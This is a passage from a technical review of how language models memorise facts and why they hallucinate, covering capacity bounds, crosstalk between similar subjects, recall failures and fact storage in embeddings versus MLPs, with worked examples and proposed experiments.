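The number of neurons is not a reliable measure of memory, though. Another design gives each first name its own number and the matching last name the negative of that number, and accepts a name if the two numbers add up to zero. Two neurons are enough to check this for any number of athletes, provided that no two share a first or last name. But a longer list needs more distinct numbers, and so more digits in the weights, which is why a general limit has to be stated in bits.

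### When accepting some falsehoods saves memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) derives such a limit for membership testing, the task of deciding whether a statement is on a list. Of u plausible statements, n are facts, and these make up the list. The facts are a random selection, so nothing about a statement indicates whether it is true. The memory holds a certain number of bits about the list and gives every statement a score between 0 and 1. Any statement not on the list counts as false, so a perfect memory could reject everything it had not seen.

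Let P be the distribution of scores among the facts and Q the distribution among the false statements. When facts are a vanishingly small share of all statements, the memory needs at least

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

bits per fact, where the sum runs over the possible scores x. To find the cheapest memory for a given error level, one chooses the P and Q that make this number as small as possible. Guo and Li prove that no memory can do better and that some memory comes arbitrarily close.

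If all facts get the same score and a share q of the false statements also gets it, the formula reduces to log₂(1/q). To see why, one can picture a long numbered list of random tests, each of which lets through a share q of all statements. All n facts pass a given test with probability qⁿ, so finding a test they all pass takes about 1/qⁿ tries. Writing down that test's number takes n log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact.

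With 10 bits per fact, the probability q that the memory accepts a statement it never stored is 1/1,024. Suppose it stores nothing about Varrak and is tested on 1,000 statements, each giving a different birthplace for him. It accepts about one of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 62%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 16.6 bits per fact.

A memory could instead forget some facts and make no false claims. Guo and Li show that this is not the best use of limited memory if the error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct verdict. Let ε_F and ε_N be the average losses allowed on facts and on false statements. Except when the limits are so loose that no memory is needed, the cheapest solution is unique:

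- Every fact gets the score x = e^(−ε_F).
- A share q = ε_N/(−ln(1 − x)) of the false statements gets the same score x.
- All other false statements get 0.

Suppose the facts are 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers. Storing the list exactly takes about 31 bits per fact. With only 10 bits per fact, a memory can either store a third of the list exactly or accept the whole list along with one in 1,024 of the numbers not on it. If facts and false statements count equally, the average loss on facts plus the average loss on false statements is about 1.1 for the first memory and 0.008 for the second. A cutoff can't fix the second memory, because any cutoff that removes the accepted falsehoods also removes every fact.

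The confidence attached to these falsehoods depends on how the training objective weights false statements against facts. With equal weights, the shared score in this example is 0.999. If false statements count 1,000 times as much as facts, the same 10 bits give a shared score of about 0.5. The number of bits determines only how many falsehoods share the facts' score, so the result is a better explanation of why a model cannot tell some falsehoods from facts than of why it sounds sure.

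Guo and Li trained small transformers, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. In a model with one parameter per string, a visible tail of false strings scored in the same high range as the facts. The false strings' scores were more spread out than the theory predicts, but the model used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the separation it achieved. In twelve further runs that fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers, the excess was 14% to 22%. These tasks closely match the theorem's assumptions, so they provide little evidence about how much of a large model's memory is used for obscure facts. Guo and Li argue that this share may be small, since language and reasoning do more to reduce the training loss.

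The theorem also doesn't determine which falsehoods a model accepts. When facts are random, the model is as likely to accept Osaka as Varrak's birthplace as it is to accept Viljandi. Confident errors under limited memory are therefore not evidence of crosstalk unless they also depend on similarity.

### Errors that need no memory limit

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arrive at confident errors without any limit on memory. They compare generating statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, given an equal mix of both. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

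error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cutoff and the share of text that they really make up. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep this difference small.

When a birthday never appears in the training data, no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the sorting error on statements about such birthdays is close to one half and V/E is about 1/364. The bound then implies that nearly everything the model generates about these birthdays is false. Unlimited memory wouldn't help, because the information was never in the data. A related bound uses the share of facts that appear exactly once, which is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained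 model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage abstaining, since they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining.

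The two theories differ in what they allow a model to do. Guo and Li let it treat every unseen statement as false, so memory is the only obstacle. Kalai and colleagues require it to match the distribution of real text, which contains true facts the model has not seen. Both effects could occur in the same model.

Neither explanation predicts that the wrong answer belongs to a neighboring fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. This looks more like guessing among plausible dates than retrieving a stored answer that scores well above the alternatives, but it is a single anecdote.

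### What a trained model returns for a name it never learned

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, tested a model on unknown keys. They trained small additional matrices in selected parts of Qwen2.5-3B to teach it 1,600 made-up identifiers, such as E000836, each with a random five-digit code. They then asked for the codes of identifiers the model had never seen. The original model declined to answer, but with any of the added matrices in place, it gave a five-digit code.

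Less than 2% of all possible codes were stored, but the answers matched a stored code 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict. Roughly a third of the answers were therefore real codes that belonged to other identifiers, which is consistent with a memory that cannot return a blank output.

Nearest-neighbor substitution explains only a small part of it. About 16% of the matching codes, or around 5% of all answers, belonged to the stored identifier with the closest hidden state. A random choice among the stored codes would give only about 0.06%, so similarity does have some effect. In one case, a question about E002050 moved the model's state toward that of E001050. But Liang and colleagues attribute most of the matches to a general bias in the output layer toward codes it learned to produce. For instance, the version with added matrices only in the MLPs gave 95991 for two different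 unknown identifiers. Such answers resemble relation-only guesses.

The distances come from the final layer of the network. The nearest key inside an MLP could belong to a different identifier, so the 16% may understate the effect of crosstalk there. But the identifiers are much more alike than most names, which could make the figure too high.

Liang and colleagues also propose detecting unknown facts by measuring how far the final hidden state lies from the nearest state of a known fact. On 196 ordinary questions about capitals, languages and continents, this distance separated all 149 right answers from all 47 wrong ones. However, they had calculated the reference states from those same 149 facts, so every right answer had a reference state of its own and no wrong answer did. When the reference states came only from facts about capitals, the distance was far worse than chance at separating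 right from wrong answers about languages.

The result for the made-up identifiers is more informative because it depends on training. When the MLP matrices had learned each code from a single question template, the distance distinguished known from unknown identifiers well for up to 100 identifiers and not at all for 1,600. With 53 templates, it distinguished them almost perfectly for 1,600. Varied wording in training seems to make the model's states for known subjects more distinct. It also helped recall, since after training on one template the model could not give a code it had learned if the question had a different word order.

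### Stored facts that a question fails to reach

A large study suggests that this last failure, which involves a stored fact, is common in leading models. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things in an article, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig.

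A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce it in its original setting. The model sees the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. It gets eight attempts at each task, and more than half of the gradable attempts must be right on at least one task. A fact counts as known if the model meets the same standard on all of four questions without the article. For a fact linking a band to a club, two questions ask for the club given the band, and two ask for the band given the club.

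GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered directly, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Thinking, meaning writing intermediate text before the answer, reduced this to 11% or 12%. In the models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. The facts need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored.

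The gap between encoded and known facts comes partly from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one task out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four, which is much harder. A model that passed each task independently 90% of the time would appear to encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real tasks about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. A gap also remains when only the easier direction counts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the item that comes later in the article, and 74% when asked for the earlier one.

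An associative memory treats a fact and its reverse as separate facts. The matrix maps the band's key to the club's value, but a question about the club uses a different key, for which the memory may have stored nothing. (The same weights contain the reverse link, since multiplying the club's value by the transposed matrix Wᵀ gives back the band's key, but the network never performs that multiplication.) Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have the reverse association, because the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when choosing from a list. But a model can check each band on the list in the forward direction, so choosing correctly does not show that it stored the reverse fact. Some of what they call recall failure is therefore missing storage under the capacity theorems' definition of a fact.

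Even so, the encoding rates are evidence that lost storage isn't the main cause of the leading models' errors on this benchmark. In a memory well past its capacity, some facts have a negative margin even for the exact key. If that were common, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 should have failed more of the encoding tests. Missing storage is a large part of the problem in small models, since Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts and Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23%. The benchmark also covers only facts from Wikipedia, which might not have an article on Varrak.

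### A noisy query beside a close neighbor

Crosstalk can also cause these recall failures, since it doesn't require a full memory. Suppose that a 100-word passage about Latvia produces a query 10% of the way from Latvia's key to Lithuania's, and that a bare question produces one 60% of the way. In the plain Hebbian memory, Riga scores 0.98 and Vilnius 0.82 with the passage, but Riga scores 0.88 and Vilnius 0.92 with the question. The test would classify the capital of Latvia as encoded but not known. Writing a few sentences about Latvia before answering could move the query back toward Latvia's key, which would look like recovery through thinking.

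If rare facts are stored more weakly, they would be more fragile in the same way. If Lithuania's fact is 10% stronger than Latvia's, a query moving from Latvia's key toward Lithuania's switches from Riga to Vilnius after 29% of the distance instead of halfway. An accurate query for Latvia still returns Riga, but a much smaller error is enough to make the answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

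Another possible explanation is that a rare fact appeared in fewer wordings, so the model learned to recall it only in a particular setting. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to the article's wording and more natural ones, so small changes in phrasing do not appear to matter much, but removing the article is a far larger change. They recorded whether each answer was right but not which subject a wrong answer belonged to, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

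### Right answers inside the network

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for traces of the right answer in the middle layers of models that gave a wrong one. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions. They call an answer readable if its first token gets a higher peak score in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. The figures here come from the revised paper, which corrects an error in how the first version processed the final layer.

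Applying the model's own output step to the intermediate layers revealed the right answer in 23% to 42% of the failures. Two other decoding methods revealed it in 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. A blind guess among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, and a control decoder trained on random labels reached 10% to 15%. So the intermediate layers hold a trace of the right answer in more failures than chance explains, but probably in a minority of them. The models answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly, and many of the facts they missed may never have been stored.

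Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final state of the network at the first token of the answer. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, it ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. This is weak evidence about whether the facts were stored, because the edit supplies the right answer from outside and would work for a fact the model had never seen. The readable failures were in fact somewhat harder to repair. Only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were correct after the edit.

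The opposite edit, which tests crosstalk more directly, lowered the strongest wrong token to the level of a typical runner-up in successful answers. It repaired only 3% to 8% of failures. In the example with the noisy query, lowering Vilnius to its usual 0.8 would be enough to bring back Riga. Most of these failures do not look like that example, where one neighbor narrowly beats a strong right answer. But if a fact was never stored, removing the neighbor's answer would only lead to another wrong one, so this test cannot rule out crosstalk, whether or not the fact was stored.

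A smaller experiment used only facts that the models could recall. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that led to the right answer and another that did not. They ran the failing prompt but replaced the MLP outputs in the last quarter of the layers with those from the successful prompt. The right token then ranked first in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a different question. Replacing the attention outputs instead worked in 24% to 64% of cases, and was significantly better than using attention outputs from a different question in only two of the eight models.

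The same MLPs thus give more useful outputs for one format than for another, although the stored fact is the same. This is consistent with the format changing the query. But the late MLPs may just pass on a difference that arose earlier, since replacing the outputs of middle layers also worked in 39% to 74% of cases.

Pairs of this kind would allow a direct test of the noisy query, which nobody appears to have run yet. For each fact, researchers would record the MLP's hidden vector under the successful and the failing format. If crosstalk causes the failure, the failing vector should lie closer to the key of a neighbor chosen in advance. Shortening the article a few words at a time would show whether the answer switches to the neighbor's when the vector overlaps equally with the fact's own key and the neighbor's key.

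## Storing facts in the embeddings instead

The tests so far all measure crosstalk inside the MLP, but training could also store a fact in its subject's embedding. The embedding for Latvia would then contain its capital, Riga, along with its currency and official language, and the MLP would only have to pick out the answer to the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer can work this way, and their experiments suggest that small ones do if training can adjust the embeddings. In such a model, the facts most likely to interfere with Riga are the other facts about Latvia, not the capital of Lithuania.

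### An embedding built from answers

Their task has N subjects and R relations, and all answers come from one shared list of N items. Each relation pairs the subjects with the answers at random, one to one. A one-layer transformer receives a subject and a relation and must return the answer. The construction has six steps:

1. Give every answer a code of 6 log₂ N numbers, each +1 or −1. Random codes can be chosen so that no two overlap by more than three quarters of the maximum.
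2. Build each subject's embedding from R blocks, one for each relation, and write the code of the matching answer into each block. Add a final entry of 0.
3. Make the embedding of relation number j all zeros, except for the number j in the final entry.
4. Let attention add the two embeddings. The result contains all of the subject's answers and the number j.
5. For block number ℓ, let the MLP compute c = 2|j − ℓ|, which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for all others. Then replace each entry v of the block with ReLU(v − c) − ReLU(−v − c). This returns v in the requested block and 0 elsewhere, because v is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1.
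6. Add up the blocks. Only the code of the right answer is left, and it scores at least a third higher than any other.

Stacking blocks is a way of summing answers, because it is the same as writing each code into its own positions of an otherwise empty vector and adding the R vectors. The separate positions are necessary because a plain sum of the vectors for Narva and Tartu would not show which city is a composer's birthplace and which is their workplace.

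The embedding has 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, so doubling the number of subjects adds only 6R dimensions. The MLP's width also grows only as R log N. But the embedding table stores one embedding for each subject, so its size grows as N × R log N. For about a million subjects and 16 relations, the table has 1,921 columns and 2 billion entries, while the MLP needs at most about 30 million weights, most of them zero.

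Moving the facts into the embeddings cannot reduce the total number of parameters much, because the 17 million random facts in this example contain about 300 million bits, which the model has to keep somewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues put the total at about the same as for a lookup table in the MLP. Using the embeddings saves computation, because the model reads only one row of the embedding table for each token, whereas it multiplies by every weight of the MLP.

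### What training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. When the input embeddings were trained, 128 dimensions were enough to learn every fact, regardless of the number of relations. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at random values, as the capacity theorems for MLPs assume, and learning every fact with 16 relations then required 512 dimensions.

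They then fixed the number of relations at 8 and varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768. With trained embeddings, the dimension needed for 95% accuracy grew with log N. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had 64 neurons, and roughly as √N when the MLP's width grew with the dimension. The two frozen-embedding rates are what one would expect if the number of MLP weights limits the number of facts.

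The MLP is also too small to hold all the facts. A model with trained embeddings and only 64 dimensions still answered 99% of the questions on 16 relations correctly. To hold those facts alone, its MLP of about 33,000 weights would have to store more than 20 bits per weight, far above the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter measured in other models. Spread over all the model's parameters, including the input and output embeddings, the facts take about 1.2 bits per parameter.

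Three further tests looked for the structure of the construction in the trained models:

- **Readout.** For each relation, the team fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to answers and applied it to subjects that they had left out of the fitting. It found the right answer almost every time in models with enough dimensions. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance.
- **Intervention.** They changed a subject's vector just enough for the readout of one relation to give a different answer. The model usually followed the change for that relation and kept its answers for the others. The team tried several versions of this change and reported the best one for each model, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.
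- **New facts.** They drew a completely new set of random facts, calculated subject embeddings that encode them, and froze the rest of the model. It answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without further training.

The test with new facts is the strongest evidence that the MLP works as a selector, because an MLP cannot look up facts it doesn't store. The test does not rule out that the MLP also stored some of the old facts.

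Garcia and colleagues ran the reverse of this test by swapping the MLP. In similar experiments by Dugan and colleagues, exchanging the MLP for one with different book-author pairs raised the loss on all other words by only about 3%. Both results can be right because Dugan, Garcia and their colleagues designed their training to keep the facts in the MLP, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues let the embeddings learn. Ordinary pretraining adjusts both the MLP and the embeddings.

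### Confusing one relation with another

A trained model uses far fewer dimensions than the construction, so the blocks have to share them. A rough calculation shows how the answers then interfere. Suppose that the embedding is a sum of R answer vectors of length 1, each rotated in a random way that depends on its relation. Undoing the rotation for birthplaces gives the right birthplace a score of 1 and turns the other answers into noise. The scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of about √(R/d), and the highest of them lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations up, as in a linear memory. The right answer typically wins if

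d > 2R log N

with the natural logarithm, or 266 dimensions for 16 relations and 4,096 subjects. Training does better than random rotations, but the growth with R log N is the same. Only R answers take part in this crosstalk, whereas in a shared table all NR facts do.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested what happens when there are too few dimensions. They trained models on 16 relations and classified the wrong answers.

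| Input embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give another answer of the same subject | Errors that give the answer of one of the ten nearest subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Random wrong answer | | | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With trained embeddings, most errors mix up facts about the same subject, like giving a person's workplace as their birthplace. At 48 dimensions, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 36% and the subject's other 15 answers a combined 34%.

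The team concludes that the pattern of errors distinguishes the two forms of storage, but a single mix-up between birthplace and workplace, or between a birth date and a death date, is compatible with both. Models with frozen embeddings, which have to use a shared table, also made such mix-ups, in one case about 100 times as often as chance. This is expected because questions about the same subject have overlapping keys.

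The experiment also provides little evidence about confusion between similar subjects. Frozen random embeddings contain no similar subjects, so the experiment couldn't test whether a table would confuse a pair like Latvia and Lithuania. Real questions also restrict the answers more. A model is unlikely to name an occupation when asked for a birthplace, while in the experiment every item on the list was a possible answer to every question. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their errors to a language model confusing two capital cities, but that mistake involves the right relation and the wrong subject, and such errors were rare in the table.

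### Similar subjects without a crowded MLP

Latvia and Lithuania share a continent, a currency and a sea, so their embeddings would be similar if each were a sum of the country's answers. This similarity alone should not make a model answer Vilnius when asked for Latvia's capital. Latvia's embedding contains Riga and not Vilnius, and the answers that the two countries share add the same noise to both. Something else would have to favor Vilnius, such as an answer vector close to Riga's. This is an inference from the construction, since no experiment has tested it with similar subjects.

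Embeddings can also store facts by their positions. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways of scoring an answer v for a subject u with embeddings e:

associative: e_u · We_v  geometric: e_u · e_v

The associative form is the familiar linear memory, with arbitrary embeddings. In the geometric form, linked items lie close together, without a table. Items that never appeared together in training can also end up close if a chain of facts links them.

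The main experiment uses a graph in which many paths of equal length lead outward from a central point. The model memorizes which points are neighbors. Given the outer end of a path, it then has to name the path's first point after the center. With a table of neighbors, this would take one lookup per step back along the path, and training gave no feedback on the steps in between. Yet transformers learned the task on graphs of up to 50,000 points, with up to 100% accuracy on paths left out of training for this task. In the trained models, the two ends of a path had similar embeddings, which reduces the task to finding a nearby point. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

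This arrangement appeared even when the team trained the model only on pairs of neighbors. Lack of room for a table cannot explain it, because small versions of the same networks learned the facts as a table when their embeddings were frozen. A table was also quicker to learn. On the smallest graphs, it formed within 2 training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The team does not explain why training then moves away from the table, but conjectures that transformers end up with a mixture of the two.

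Storage by position can produce nearest-neighbor substitutions without any MLP. For example, Latvia and Riga might share one vector of length 1, and Lithuania and Vilnius another, with an overlap of 0.8 between the two vectors because all four names belong to the same region. A query about Latvia then gives Riga a score of 1 and Vilnius 0.8, as in the Hebbian memory with two similar keys. This happens even if no other facts are stored. If training keeps only the strongest directions, it may drop the weak ones that separate the two countries, which would make the scores equal.

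Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from such a memory as approximate and warn that it may produce false associations, but did not measure these errors. They also say that the associative view is sufficient for unrelated facts. Their tasks are purely symbolic, and they do not know how to separate the two forms in a network with many layers.

The following comparison combines their account with that of Ravfogel and colleagues. Entries marked "inference" have no direct test.

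| | Shared table in the MLP | Sum of answers in the embedding | Storage by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer of the same subject | Above chance in the small models | The main error in the small models | Possible if both answers lie close to the subject (inference) |
| The answer of a similar subject | Expected if their keys overlap (inference) | Rare with random facts; otherwise expected mainly if the answers are similar (inference) | Expected (inference) |
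| Effect of adding more subjects | Needs a much larger dimension or MLP | Needs only slightly more dimensions | Unknown |

### Signs of summed answers in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear readouts in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal vector for a subject to the output vector for the first token of the answer, then tested it on other subjects. In a check on an established dataset, they used only facts for which the model ranked the right token among its top three. The map from the best layer ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

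The results differed widely between relations. In the two Llama models, the readout was right for about 85% of people's languages but only 30% to 35% of their birthplaces. A readout can also succeed without finding a stored fact, because a name often reveals a person's gender or likely language. These experiments are also correlational, because the team did not change the pretrained models' internal vectors to see whether the answers changed too.

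Readability was above zero at the input embeddings, but it rose through the layers and usually peaked in the second half of the network. For people, the average score rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. The score is 1 when the right token ranks first and 1/2 when it ranks second. Most of this structure therefore does not seem to come directly from the embedding table.

One likely reason is that some names span several tokens. A rare surname has no row of its own in the embedding matrix, and its tokens also occur in other names, so the input embeddings have no obvious place to store the person's birthplace. When the team trained a small transformer on sentences about real people, companies and films, a readout from the input embeddings was right 71% of the time. In a similar experiment where every entity had a single token, it was right more than 97% of the time.

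Some newer architectures have extra embedding tables inside the network. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the three matrices in gated MLPs with a table that has a row for each token. Swapping Spain's rows for Germany's changed the model's answer from Madrid to Berlin, although the prompt still said Spain. This shows that the rows determine which facts the model retrieves, but not that they contain those facts. The researchers describe the rows as addresses for the next matrix, and the swap would also produce Berlin if the facts were stored in that matrix, which all tokens share.

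*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) uses embedding tables with rows for short sequences of tokens, so a name of several tokens can have its own entry. With these tables switched off, a trained model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may come from the fact that the model was never trained without the tables. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the released model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in two of its layers, so a search for crosstalk that covers only its MLPs could miss some of the stored facts.

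### How both forms could coexist

Lookup in the MLPs and selection from a sum could be two stages of the same process. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that lookup first adds many attributes to the subject's vector in the early and middle layers. It also proposes that the geometric account describes the resulting vector, and that the relation determines which attributes are selected from it. The lookup stage agrees with the first step of recall that Geva and colleagues traced in 2023. Ravfogel and colleagues also expect the summed structure to form in the middle layers when names have several tokens.

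If this is right, crosstalk could enter at either stage. Similar subjects might interfere when the early MLPs look up the attributes, and the attributes of one subject might interfere when later layers select among them. A pretrained model shows signs of the second problem. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that extract facts about a subject, such as Michael Jordan, even when those facts are irrelevant to the question. Evidence for the right answer has to outweigh them, but the observation does not show how often it fails to.

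To separate lookup from selection in a pretrained model, researchers could repeat the test with new facts in a middle layer. They would write a made-up birthplace into a subject's vector, leave the person's other attributes unchanged, and freeze the remaining layers. If the model returned the new birthplace and otherwise answered as before, the later layers would be acting as selectors. Next, they would switch off the earlier MLPs in a normal run. If the true birthplace then disappeared from the vector, those MLPs had supplied it. Positive results in both tests would support the combined account. Copying Lithuania's vector into a question about Latvia would not be enough, since the model should answer Vilnius under either account.

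A negative result in the second test would be harder to interpret. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* finds that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can retrieve the same fact through several different subsets of their layers. If the model still recalled the birthplace without some of the early MLPs, the fact might have been stored in the embeddings, or other layers might have retrieved it instead.
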